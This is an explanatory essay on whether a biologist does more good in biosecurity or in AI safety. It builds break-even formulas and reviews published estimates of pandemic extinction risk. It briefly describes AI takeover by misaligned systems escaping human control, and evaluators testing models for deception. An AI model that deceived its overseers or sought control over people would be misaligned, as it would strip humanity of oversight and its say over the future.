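# Choosing between a career in AI safety and a career in biosecurity: the expected-value comparison for a biologist

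## The decision and the terms needed to state it

Biosecurity is the effort to prevent, detect and contain dangerous disease outbreaks, whether they start naturally, through a laboratory accident or through a deliberate attack. AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing great harm, especially by escaping human control. Some people enter either field because they want to lower the chance of human extinction or a disaster nearly as bad. A biologist who shares that aim already has training that is useful in biosecurity, and has to decide whether to work there or move into AI safety.

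A biologist facing this choice might be a graduate with a master's degree in microbiology, or a postdoctoral researcher who has spent six years on influenza. Staying near biology might mean joining a group that sequences wastewater to look for unfamiliar viruses, or advising a health ministry on laboratory safety. Moving to AI safety might mean studying machine learning or technology policy for a year or more, then taking a junior post among people who started earlier. The result is uncertain either way, because a pandemic may never come, AI systems may prove easy to control, and one person's work may change nothing even if the danger is real.

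### Expected value

Expected value is the standard tool for comparing actions with uncertain results. It is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, gives a simple example in *Expected value*. A rescue effort with a 10% chance of saving 100 people has an expected value of 10 lives, because 0.10 × 100 = 10. An effort with a 20% chance of saving 50 people has the same expected value, so the two are equally good by this measure, although each will probably save nobody.

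The expected value of a career also includes its possible bad outcomes. A biologist who searches for overlooked threats may find one and, by publishing it, give a method to someone who wants to use it. People in the field call such knowledge an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. A career can therefore have a negative expected value even when the person means well.

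80,000 Hours treats expected value as an ideal but warns that explicit estimates can go badly wrong when the model behind them is mistaken or leaves something out. It makes few numerical estimates of careers itself and relies mostly on proxies: the scale of a problem, its neglectedness (how few people and how little money are already devoted to it, relative to its size) and its tractability (how much of it a given amount of extra work would solve). These advisers usually avoid putting numbers on a choice like the one between biosecurity and AI safety, but doing so lets people dispute each number separately.

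A deeper problem is how to weigh very small probabilities of very large stakes. 80,000 Hours imagines a gamble that has a 51% chance of making the world's future twice as valuable and otherwise destroys the world. The expected value is arguably positive, yet most people would refuse, and someone who kept accepting would almost certainly end the world. Philosophers have not agreed on what should replace expected value here, because the alternatives produce their own paradoxes. The career decision partly resembles this gamble, because one person's effect on the risk of extinction is tiny and the stakes are enormous. A reader who distrusts multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes has a reason to trust the comparison less, in both fields.

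### Catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

A global catastrophe is an event that does severe damage across the world, but there is no agreed threshold for how severe the damage must be. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked subject experts and experienced forecasters about extreme events, set the threshold at the death of 10% or more of humanity. Based on the death tolls in 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, COVID-19 falls well short of this, with about seven million recorded deaths and a true toll that may be far larger. So does the 1918 influenza, which killed perhaps 2.5% to 5% of the people then alive. The Black Death, at about 10%, is roughly at the threshold.

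The risk of a biological disaster of this kind is called global catastrophic biological risk, or GCBR. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first working definition in July 2017. In this report, a GCBR is the risk of a biological event severe enough to do lasting damage worldwide, whether or not it could cause extinction. Much of the concern is about engineered pandemics, which begin with a pathogen that people made or modified and then released by accident or on purpose.

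Extinction also needs a careful definition, though it sounds simpler. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) points out that humanity must die out eventually, if only when the universe can no longer support life, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe. She also doesn't think the biological species is quite what matters, because nothing terrible would have happened if *Homo sapiens* evolved into a different species with the same capacities for thought and feeling. The best extinction-based definition, in her view, is therefore the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth.

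Even that leaves out cases that researchers on these risks fear about as much. Greaves describes a pandemic or nuclear war that leaves survivors at subsistence level, in a world where advanced civilisation never returns. In another of her cases, a totalitarian regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, and most future people live badly. The wider term, existential catastrophe, includes these cases. It means human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. The term is awkward to apply because an observer could not be sure that a loss was permanent. For example, a dictatorship that looked permanent might fall after a century.

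A biologist who reads both government documents and the research literature will find "existential risk" used in two senses. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines it narrowly, as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. It uses "global catastrophic risk" for events that could significantly harm or set back civilisation at the global scale, and sets no death toll.

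Which of two dangers ranks as worse can depend on whether they are compared by expected deaths or by the probability of extinction. Suppose a world of eight billion people faces two hazards. Hazard A has a 10% chance of killing a fifth of humanity and, separately, a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. Hazard B has a 1% chance of killing everyone and otherwise does no harm. The expected deaths are about 161 million from A (160 million from the lesser disaster and 0.8 million from extinction) and 80 million from B. A is therefore about twice as bad as B by expected deaths, although B is 100 times as likely to cause extinction.

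How much that matters depends on the value of the people who would otherwise have lived. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. Extinction is about 1% worse if only people alive today count, but far worse if future generations count too, because the survivors of the milder war could have had descendants for a very long time. If the Earth stays habitable for another 100 million years, with one generation a century, there would be a million generations to come.

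The argument that extinction is especially bad because it prevents future lives follows naturally, as Greaves notes, from totalism, the view that the goodness of a world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. The badness of losing those lives is much less clear under person-affecting views, which hold roughly that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone. Some philosophers give such priority to preventing suffering that early extinction might not be bad at all, and others reach a similar conclusion by counting the harm humans do to animals. A biologist with person-affecting sympathies should give more weight to expected deaths, and so to pandemics that kill a great many people without causing extinction.

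An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems that do not share human aims gain lasting control over humanity. A death count is a poor measure of how bad this would be, because a takeover might kill everyone or might leave billions of people alive with no further say in what happens to them. The second outcome would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. A comparison limited to extinction would leave it out, along with a pandemic from which civilisation never recovers.

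### What people in the two fields do

Biosecurity includes many kinds of jobs. Detection teams collect wastewater or nasal swabs and use metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for known pathogens. Computational biologists then search the data for sequences that seem engineered or are becoming more common. Engineers work on protective equipment such as elastomeric respirators, reusable masks that, according to 80,000 Hours, typically filter out 99% of incoming particles, cost less than $50 and can be stored for more than ten years. Others work on disinfecting air with far-UVC (a short-wavelength ultraviolet light) or glycol vapours. Laboratory scientists develop medical countermeasures, including vaccines and drugs that would work against many pathogens. Policy staff press governments to stockpile masks, make DNA-synthesis companies screen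 their orders and customers, and restrict experiments that could make a virus more dangerous. Much of the work is less scientific than an outsider might expect. 80,000 Hours' *Pandemic prevention and biosecurity* gives the example of an early-warning network, which needs people who can win government contracts and handle procurement rules that differ from place to place.

AI safety workers spend most of their time at a computer; 80,000 Hours describes most of the work as "research, advocacy, programming, and writing". Much of the technical work starts from the fact that developers build modern AI systems by repeatedly adjusting an enormous set of numbers until the outputs improve, not by writing rules for the system's behaviour. Nobody can work out the resulting behaviour by reading the numbers. Alignment researchers look for training methods that make a system pursue what its designers intended,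 and on an ordinary day they may train a small model, change one part of the procedure and measure what happens. Evaluators test finished models for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice through a hazardous laboratory procedure. Interpretability researchers study which of the numbers inside a model produce a given behaviour. People in governance draft laws and company safety rules, or work on agreements between states. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, also says the technology requires governance and international cooperation as well as safety research.

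Some jobs belong to both fields, so for people in them the choice is partly about what to call the work. A biologist can test whether AI models give useful help to someone building a pathogen, or work on limits to the most powerful biological design tools. 80,000 Hours also says that policy skills overlap, since officials in both areas have to weigh a new technology's benefits against its dangers, and suggests that one career could reduce both risks.

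### The ranking by 80,000 Hours

The 80,000 Hours ranking of the world's most pressing problems is a natural reference point because so many people with this aim consult it. The current list puts AI takeover first, the use of AI by small groups or authoritarian leaders to seize and keep power second, and catastrophic pandemics third. AI and pandemics have both been among its top problems since 2016. The concern about power grabs is newer. 80,000 Hours added a profile of it near the top in *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025), because it might matter even more than AI takeover for people choosing where to work.

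80,000 Hours ranks AI above pandemics, but its account of pandemic risk calls pandemics "probably not massively less pressing" than AI. It thinks an existential catastrophe is more likely to come from AI than from biology, and that AI safety is more neglected. In favor of biosecurity, it cites the better-established science of disease and wider agreement among experts about what to do. It also concedes that the danger from AI is more speculative, since pandemics have already killed tens of millions of people.

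The order can reverse for an individual. 80,000 Hours says that a person with a biology background, or one who finds biological risk much more motivating, could do more good in biosecurity even if the risk is lower and the field less neglected. The reason is personal fit, which means how productive a particular person would be in a job compared with a typical person hired for it. It suggests that a better-fitting opportunity might multiply someone's impact by 100, but offers no calculation for the figure. If differences in fit are ever that large, they could outweigh a modest gap between two problems.

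The ranking deserves some caution. In April 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on the transition to artificial general intelligence (AI that can learn as wide a range of tasks as a human can), and it no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to advanced AI. It describes this focus as a significant bet that would look worse if AI progress stalled or the risks proved lower than it thinks. It is also "pretty sure" that the ordering is wrong in at least some ways. And because the list orders problems by what an additional person could do in general, it doesn't account for individual experience, such as a virologist's ten years in the lab.

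### What the comparison needs

To check whether the ranking holds for her, a biologist needs the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI and from pandemics. She also needs a rough idea of when each might happen, because work that produces results after the danger has arrived is worth little. Finally, she needs to know how the risks affect each other. If AI makes it easier to build a pathogen, part of the pandemic risk is also an AI risk, and people in either field may be able to reduce it.

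The biologist also has to estimate the effect of one more worker, which is the share of each risk that a single career removes, given how many people already work on it and how well their methods work. That share will differ from person to person, so she has to estimate her own productivity in each field and her comparative advantage, which is being better placed than others for one job relative to another. A short formula can combine these quantities, but she still has to decide how much weight to give the deaths of people now alive relative to the loss of everyone who might have come after them.

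## A formula for comparing the two careers

Suppose a biologist wants only to lower the probability of an existential catastrophe, and thinks that one caused by a pandemic would be as bad as one caused by AI. Let R be the probability of a catastrophe from one of these sources over the period she cares about. Let f be the fraction of that risk her whole career would remove, which is her fractional reduction. The value of the career is then

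value = R × f × V

where V is the value the world would lose in a catastrophe. If R is 10% and f is one in a million, her career lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in ten million.

V is the same for both careers, so it drops out of the comparison. Biosecurity is the better choice when R_bio × f_bio is larger than R_AI × f_AI, or equivalently when

f_bio / f_AI > R_AI / R_bio

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio, which is how many times larger her fractional reduction in risk must be in biosecurity than in AI safety for the two careers to be equally valuable. If an AI catastrophe is five times as likely as a biological one, biosecurity is the more valuable career only if the fraction of biological risk she could remove is more than five times the fraction of AI risk she could remove.

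The biologist can calculate the ratio without knowing how much the future is worth, but only if the two catastrophes are equally bad, because otherwise V doesn't cancel. Someone who thinks both probabilities are ten times too high will still get the same ratio. The formula leaves out pandemics that kill millions without threatening civilisation, so a biologist who cares about those deaths for their own sake should add them to the biosecurity side.

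### A version that counts the risk twice

*A pseudo mathematical formulation of direct work choice* (2022) proposes a similar comparison. It was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can. The post uses R for the probability that a risk causes human extinction before 2100, and T for a person's tractability, which is the expected reduction in the probability of extinction if that person specialises in the risk for some number of years.

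The writer's advice depends on how much more dangerous AI is than biology. If AI is about three times as dangerous, anyone whose T_bio is higher than their T_AI should probably work in biosecurity. If AI is about 100 times as dangerous, a person should work on AI unless their T_AI is close to zero or their T_bio is around 1,000 times as large. The writer thinks such a large gap between T_bio and T_AI is possible for some people but unlikely, especially early in a career.

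The writer's rule counts the size of the risk twice, because T already includes it. Suppose R_AI is 20% and R_bio is 0.2%, and a biologist would lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 10 million in AI safety or 3 in 10 million in biosecurity. Biosecurity is then three times as good. Under the writer's rule, she would still choose AI safety, because R_AI is 100 times R_bio and T_bio is only three times T_AI.

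"Reducing a risk by 10%" can mean two things that are easy to confuse. The essay *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* distinguishes them. A relative reduction of 10% takes a risk of 80% down to 72%, while an absolute reduction of 10% takes it down to 70%. A relative (or fractional) reduction f changes a risk R to (1 − f) × R, and an absolute reduction d changes it to R − d. The two are equivalent when d = f × R.

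Defining T as a fraction fixes the problem and makes T the same as f. In the example, f_AI is 5 in 10 million and f_bio is 1,500 in 10 million. Their ratio is 300, three times the break-even ratio of 100, so biosecurity is again three times as good. This definition also changes the forum advice. When AI is three times as dangerous, T_bio has to be more than three times T_AI, not just larger than T_AI, as the writer said. When AI is 100 times as dangerous, the threshold is 100, not 1,000.

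Despite the error, separating the risk from the person's effect on it helps show where people disagree. The *Pseudo mathematical formulation* post describes a forum dispute that began with the claim that even most biologists who care about the long-term future should work on AI, because the field needs so many different skills. In the most popular reply, which used nuclear war as an example, a commenter agreed that AI was the bigger risk but argued that a person very well suited to nuclear issues might still reduce extinction risk more by working on those. This disagreement is about f, so a better estimate of R_AI would not settle it.

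### Correcting for the other catastrophe

The simple formula considers each risk alone, but preventing a pandemic from ending humanity has no lasting benefit if AI ends it instead. In *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice*, Jonas works out what follows if the risks are independent, meaning that one catastrophe happening would not change the probability of the other.

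Humanity then avoids both with probability

(1 − R_AI) × (1 − R_bio)

If the AI risk R_AI and the biological risk R_bio are independent, the chance of avoiding both is (1 − R_AI) × (1 − R_bio). An AI safety career that lowers R_AI by an absolute amount d_AI raises this chance by d_AI × (1 − R_bio). A biosecurity career that lowers R_bio by d_bio raises it by d_bio × (1 − R_AI). Dividing both gains by (1 − R_AI) × (1 − R_bio) gives d_AI / (1 − R_AI) for AI safety and d_bio / (1 − R_bio) for biosecurity, so the better career is the one with the larger d / (1 − R). Other independent risks, such as asteroids, multiply both gains by the same factor and don't affect the choice.

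Jonas illustrates the rule with a 90% risk from AI and a 10% risk from biology. The AI reduction is divided by 0.1 and the biological one by 0.9, so a given absolute reduction is worth nine times as much in AI safety. For a given d, a high risk from AI makes work on AI more valuable and work on anything else less so. Many people would expect the opposite, because they think a nearly hopeless problem isn't worth the effort. They may be right that it isn't, but only if d is small.

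*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) derives an equivalent rule for dividing a budget among several risks. In its example, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one danger and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%).

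They also tested whether people see this. In their first experiment, 783 Americans divided an imaginary $100 million among three disasters, aiming to minimise the chance that any of them happened. The participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive. In a second experiment, the researchers told some participants how much the full budget would multiply the chance of avoiding each disaster, and those participants did no better. Policymakers might do better than these laypeople, but a biologist should probably calculate this correction rather than trust her intuition.

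For fractional reductions, replace d with f × R. The quantity to compare becomes f × R / (1 − R). An event with probability p has odds of p / (1 − p), so the corrected condition for choosing biosecurity is

f_bio / f_AI > (odds of AI catastrophe) / (odds of biological catastrophe)

Two published pairs of estimates show how much the correction matters. In *Ajeya's quick takes*, Ajeya Cotra puts existential risk at about 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biology. At the midpoints, 25% and 2%, the simple break-even ratio is 12.5. The odds are 0.333 and 0.0204, so the corrected ratio is 16.3. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* discusses the estimates in Ord's book *The Precipice*, which for the next 100 years are 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. These give a simple ratio of 3 and a corrected ratio of 3.2.

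| AI risk | Biological risk | Simple break-even ratio | Corrected break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 30 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 25% | 2% | 12.5 | 16.3 |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 81 |

The correction multiplies the simple ratio by (1 − R_bio) / (1 − R_AI). If both risks are 10% or lower, it changes the ratio by at most about 11%, and a biologist can ignore it. It matters a lot if you think an AI catastrophe is likely, as the last row shows.

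Imprecise probabilities usually matter more. Ord meant his figures to show only the right order of magnitude, so a ratio of 3 between them is well within their margin of error. The ends of Cotra's ranges give corrected ratios from about 8 (20% for AI and 3% for biology) to about 42 (30% and 1%). But she thinks a number of generalists, people who are strongest in operations or analysis, should probably move from AI to biosecurity. If she is judging by existential risk alone, and the midpoints are her best guesses, she must think the share of biological risk these people could remove is more than 16 times the share of AI risk they could remove.

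### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The proxies that 80,000 Hours relies on, scale, neglectedness and tractability, come from a wider framework for comparing global problems, in which scale is called importance. According to the forum's reference entry, *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the approach around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative version in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours adopted it under the names scale, solvability and neglectedness. The essay *Against neglectedness*, which argues that the framework gives too much weight to its last factor, sets out the three definitions as ratios:

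- Scale: how much good comes from solving 1% of the problem
- Solvability: what percentage of the problem a 1% rise in resources would solve
- Neglectedness: the percentage by which one more person or dollar raises the resources

Multiplying scale, solvability and neglectedness cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra person. For an existential risk, scale corresponds to R, because removing a larger risk does more good. Solvability times neglectedness is the share of the problem that one extra person solves, which is f for a typical newcomer.

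Suppose 1,000 people work on a problem, and doubling their number would solve 10% of it. One more person increases the workforce by 0.1% and so solves roughly 0.1% × 10%, or 0.01%, of the problem. In a field of 100 people where doubling the workforce would also solve 10% of the problem, one more person would solve about 0.1% of it. Joining the smaller field would then do as much good as joining the larger one even if the smaller field's risk were only a tenth as large.

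These figures are for a typical newcomer, so a particular biologist has to multiply them by her personal fit. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* scores a reasonable fit as 2 and an exceptional fit as 4, on a scale where a two-point difference means a factor of ten. For a biologist who is an exceptional fit for biosecurity and a reasonable fit for AI safety, personal fit therefore favours biosecurity by a factor of ten. If the two fields were otherwise alike, that would exceed a break-even ratio of 3.2 but not one of 16.3.

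A biologist using the informal version of the framework can easily count the same factor twice, as 80,000 Hours warns. If she has already used the small number of AI safety workers to estimate f_AI, giving AI safety a bonus for being neglected would count its neglectedness twice. She also has to define each problem in the same way throughout. If R_bio covers every kind of pandemic but she counts only the people working on far-UVC, she will overestimate her share of the solution.

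The headcount is a good guide only when returns diminish, so that each newcomer achieves less than the one before. 80,000 Hours thinks this is normal for whole problems, though less so inside a single organisation. A research area that needs a dozen people before it can produce anything useful would be an exception, because the twelfth person might matter more than the second.

80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem is better to work on than another when their total scores differ by four points (a factor of 100), but considers a three-point difference (a factor of about 32) closer to a tie. By that standard, neither a factor of 3.2 nor a factor of 16.3 is decisive by itself.

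### Where the formula breaks down

AI and pandemics are probably not independent risks, if only because AI might help people make pathogens. A commenter on Jonas's post similarly pointed out that some uncertainties, such as whether civilisation would recover from a collapse, affect several risks at once. Jonas replied that the uncertainties about AI and about pandemics are probably unrelated, but this is harder to accept if AI makes biotechnology more dangerous.

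A more general formula also covers risks that are not independent. Preventing one catastrophe helps only if the other does not happen, so the break-even ratio is the probability of an AI catastrophe without a biological one, divided by the probability of a biological catastrophe without an AI one. With independent risks of 25% for AI and 2% for biology, these probabilities are 24.5% and 1.5%, and the ratio is 16.3, as before. If half of the futures with a biological catastrophe also had an AI catastrophe, the probabilities would be 24% and 1%, and the ratio would be 24. If none of them did, the ratio would be 12.5.

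A ratio between two separate careers leaves out jobs that reduce both risks. The two gains from such a job have to be added. For example, a hypothetical job testing AI models for dangerous biological abilities removes 1 millionth of the AI risk and 10 millionths of the biological risk. If the AI risk is again 25%, the biological risk is 2%, and the two are independent, the job raises the chance of survival by about 0.245 millionths through AI and 0.15 millionths through biology. The total is about 1.6 times the gain from an AI safety job that removes only the same millionth of AI risk.

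Work can also do harm, which makes f negative. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026) presents a calculator for the value of an AI safety career. Its author later found an error in the figure for the probability of catastrophe and now endorses the post only as an illustration of sceptical assumptions. One commenter pointed out a bigger problem, which is that the model ignores the possibility that safety research makes AI easier to sell and so speeds up its development. The author suggested a 90% chance that doubling the workforce lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%, which gives an expected reduction of 8%. The commenter thought it more important for a newcomer to have a theory of how past safety work did harm and how to avoid repeating it. Biosecurity work can also do harm, through information hazards. If the expected f in either field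 is negative or close to zero, the ratio of the two is useless, and the biologist should compare R × f for each career directly.

Her estimates of R and f may also be linked. If she thinks AI is dangerous because controlling it is very hard, one researcher probably solves a smaller share of the problem. Suppose the AI risk is equally likely to be 5%, with an f of 10 in a million, or 45%, with an f of 1 in a million. Multiplying the average risk, 25%, by the average f, 5.5 in a million, gives an expected reduction of about 1.4 in a million. The correct figure, found by multiplying R and f in each case before averaging, is about 0.48 in a million, so using the averages makes the AI career look almost three times as good as it is.

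The largest difficulty is that nobody knows f to within a factor of ten. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* gives a deliberately low estimate and a median one. In the low case, 10,000 researchers together have a 1% chance of lowering the risk by 1%, an expected reduction of 1 in 100 million per researcher. In the median case, 2,500 researchers have a 50% chance of lowering it by 5%, or 1 in 100,000 per researcher. These two estimates from a single paper differ by a factor of 1,000, far more than the roughly fivefold gap between the break-even ratios of 3.2 and 16.3.

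Expected value depends on the average effect of each career, not on the average of their ratio, and with uncertainty this wide the two can give different answers. Suppose f_AI is equally likely to be either of those figures, and f_bio is certainly 1 in 100,000. The expected value of f_AI is then about 1 in 200,000, so f_bio is only twice as large and AI safety has the higher expected value at either break-even ratio. Averaging the ratio f_bio / f_AI, which is either 1 or 1,000, gives about 500 and would wrongly favour biosecurity by a wide margin.

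In the discussion of *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, the calculator's author considers extending it to pandemics and nuclear war, but would act on the comparison only if one career came out at least about five times better. That threshold is a hunch and may be too low, because a biologist who is unsure of f by a factor of 1,000 could get a fivefold difference in favor of either career by slightly changing her guesses.

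## The probability that a pandemic causes extinction

A pandemic that killed 99.9% of the world's eight billion people would leave eight million alive, and humanity would go extinct only if they died out too. *Extinction of the human species* points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children.

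No pandemic has come close to causing human extinction, so researchers cannot estimate R_bio, the biological risk in the formula, directly from the historical record. Published estimates for the next century or so range from about 1 in 600,000 to Toby Ord's 1 in 30, which also includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. Most of this roughly 20,000-fold gap comes from differences in how people extrapolate from ordinary outbreaks to ones nobody has seen.

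### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, which would be very surprising if natural hazards often wiped out species like ours. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, turn this observation into a limit. They assume that the yearly risk of extinction from all natural causes, μ, stays constant. The probability of surviving for t years is then

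P(survival) = e^(−μt)

If the yearly risk of human extinction from natural causes were 1 in 10,000, the chance of humanity lasting 200,000 years would be e^(−20), or about 1 in 500 million. At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance would be roughly one in a million, and at 1 in 87,000 it would be 1 in 10. "An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" concludes that the yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Over a century, those limits are about 0.7% and 0.1%. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* about two million years ago makes the limits ten times lower, which reduces the second to around 0.01% per century.

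These figures are ceilings for asteroids, volcanoes, disease and everything else in nature together. The share that belongs to pandemics could be much smaller.

One objection is that only a surviving species can estimate its extinction risk from its own history, so a long history might reflect luck rather than safety. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with models in which early humans had to reach some threshold, such as language or writing, before they could study their past. If the risk of extinction had always been high, the few lineages that reached the threshold would mostly have done so quickly and would have short histories, whereas ours is long. In the simplest model, correcting for this survivorship bias changes the limits on extinction risk by less than a factor of two. The correction becomes large only if reaching the threshold nearly always takes close to 200,000 years.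 They find that implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

Past death tolls are consistent with a low risk of extinction from natural pandemics. Besides the Black Death and the 1918 influenza, Gregory Lewis's profile for 80,000 Hours, *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, lists two other disasters as near misses. The Plague of Justinian in the sixth century may have killed about 3% of the world's population, although researchers who surveyed papyri, inscriptions and pollen from the period found little sign of a major disaster. The diseases that Europeans brought to the Americas were a major cause of the roughly 80% fall in Mexico's native population in the sixteenth century. Some groups elsewhere in the Americas lost up to 98%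 of their people, but the rest of the world was barely affected.

The American epidemics are the best evidence that disease can destroy a society. They are weaker evidence about extinction, because even losses of 98% left survivors and no inhabited continent today is cut off from the diseases of the others. Biologists have confirmed only one mammal extinction caused by disease, that of a rat on Christmas Island.

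The historical limit applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or fallen. Air travel, crowded cities and large herds of farm animals may have made natural pandemics more dangerous, while sanitation, vaccines and better general health have made them less so. 80,000 Hours cites a modelling study in which a repeat of the 1918 influenza would kill a similar number of people today, and so a much smaller share of the population. It thinks that, on balance, the danger of a natural global catastrophe has fallen. The limit is still useful even if the danger has risen, because natural disease could carry a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 1,000 only if modern conditions had raised the risk to at least 14 times the highest rate that the fossil record allows.

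Ord puts the existential risk from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000 over the next century. Because the fossil record suggests that extinction is unlikely, he thinks most of this risk comes from a permanent collapse. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) objects that Ord gives no real argument for the number. He writes that nobody believes 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would include an existential catastrophe. A commenter replied that the right comparison is with 10,000 different natural pandemics, some far more lethal than COVID-19. That comparison is fairer, but it doesn't yield an estimate of the risk either. The dispute matters little for a career choice, because Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times as large.

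### Extrapolating from past attacks and wars

Engineered pathogens have no comparable track record, and biological attacks so far have been small. *From pandemics to preparedness* counts 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019. The most famous attack of that period, the anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001, killed five people. Extrapolating from attacks of this size to one that kills all eight billion people requires an assumption about how quickly attacks become rarer as they become deadlier.

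Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, assume that death tolls follow a power law. Under a power law, making the death toll ten times larger always divides the probability by the same number, whether the starting point is 10 deaths or 10 million. For attacks that kill at least one person, the formula is

P(x or more deaths) = x^(−α)

The exponent α sets how fast the probability falls. Earlier research on terrorism with chemical and biological weapons put it at about 0.5, so an attack ten times as deadly is about a third as likely. About 1 attack in 32 would then kill 1,000 people or more, and about 1 in 70,000 would kill more than five billion.

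The paper turns this into an extinction risk by assuming one attack a year and a 10% chance that an attack killing more than five billion people eventually leads to extinction, for example because society breaks down. This gives a risk of 1.4 in a million per year, or 0.014% per century. It models war similarly, with an exponent of 0.41 from data on 97 wars between 1820 and 1997. It assumes a new war every two years, a 10% chance that biological weapons are responsible when a war kills more than five billion people, and the same 10% chance that extinction follows. This gives a risk of 0.005% per century.

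A separate model covers research accidents. It starts from a risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which estimated a yearly chance of between 0.002% and 0.1% that an accident in American research on potentially pandemic pathogens would start a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie double this to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiply it by four, assuming that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States. They also assume that 1 in 10,000 of the resulting pandemics would be an existential catastrophe, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".

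They compare these models with an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risk. The participants had no training in giving calibrated probabilities, and the survey made no correction for who chose to respond. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has since put similar questions to forecasters much more carefully.

| Method | Extinction risk per century |
|---|---|
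| 2008 survey, engineered pandemics (median, to 2100) | 2% |
| 2008 survey, natural pandemics (median, to 2100) | 0.05% |
| Power law, terrorism | 0.014% |
| Power law, war | 0.005% |
| Research accidents and misuse | 0.00016% to 0.008% |

The survey's figure for engineered pandemics is more than 12,000 times the accident model's lowest result. The authors offer all of the figures only as rough order-of-magnitude estimates.

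The power-law results depend heavily on the exponent. The next table keeps the terrorism model's other assumptions and changes only α.

| Exponent α | Extinction risk per century | About 1 in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2% | 80 |
| 0.4 | 0.13% | 760 |
| 0.5 | 0.014% | 7,100 |
| 0.6 | 0.0015% | 66,000 |
| 0.7 | 0.00016% | 620,000 |

Changing the exponent by 0.1 changes the answer by a factor of about nine, because the difference compounds over almost ten powers of ten. An exponent of about 0.26 would produce Ord's 1 in 30. The assumed frequency of attacks matters much less. Replacing one attack a year with 33 attacks in 50 years lowers the risk by only a third.

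It isn't clear that a single exponent should apply to attacks of every size. A chemical weapon, or a disease that doesn't pass between people, kills roughly in proportion to how much of it the attacker spreads, while a contagious pathogen multiplies, so small attacks of the first kind may be very weak evidence about large attacks with contagious pathogens. 80,000 Hours also says that other factors may shape the distribution at the extreme end. The resulting estimate could be too high or too low. Millett and Snyder-Beattie regard their models as conservative because the historical data leave out what they consider the main source of future risk, technology that makes advanced biological weapons cheaper and easier to build. Thorstad points out that even the most favourable published power-law estimate is orders of magnitude below Ord's.

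Low estimates like these can still justify work on extreme risks, depending on whose lives count. Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider a hypothetical $250 billion programme to strengthen health systems, which they assume would cut the extinction risk by 1%. If future generations count fully, the programme costs between $18 and $50 per year of life saved under the power-law models. If benefits and costs are discounted by 5% a year, the cost rises to between $190,000 and $500,000, well above the $100,000 that rich countries commonly treat as a reasonable price in health care. The 2008 survey's higher risk estimates give a discounted cost of between $1,300 and $52,000, which is below that threshold. A biologist who cares mainly about people alive today and trusts the power-law estimates therefore has little reason to choose biosecurity to prevent extinction.

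### A chain of factors

Another approach is to list the steps that would have to happen for a pandemic to end humanity, estimate the probability of each given the earlier ones, and multiply the probabilities. Somebody has to release a dangerous pathogen, by accident or on purpose. It has to spread worldwide and be lethal enough to kill nearly everyone it infects. Masks, isolation, drugs and vaccines have to fail, and the survivors have to die out or never rebuild.

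The values below are invented to illustrate the method. The middle column covers accidents, and the last column covers attacks by someone who has designed a pathogen to kill everyone.

| Factor | Accident | Attack meant to kill everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Release at some point in the century | 50% | 2% |
| Worldwide spread | 30% | 80% |
| Extreme lethality | 5% | 50% |
| Failure of the response | 20% | 50% |
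| No recovery | 10% | 20% |
| **All five** | **0.015%** | **0.08%** |

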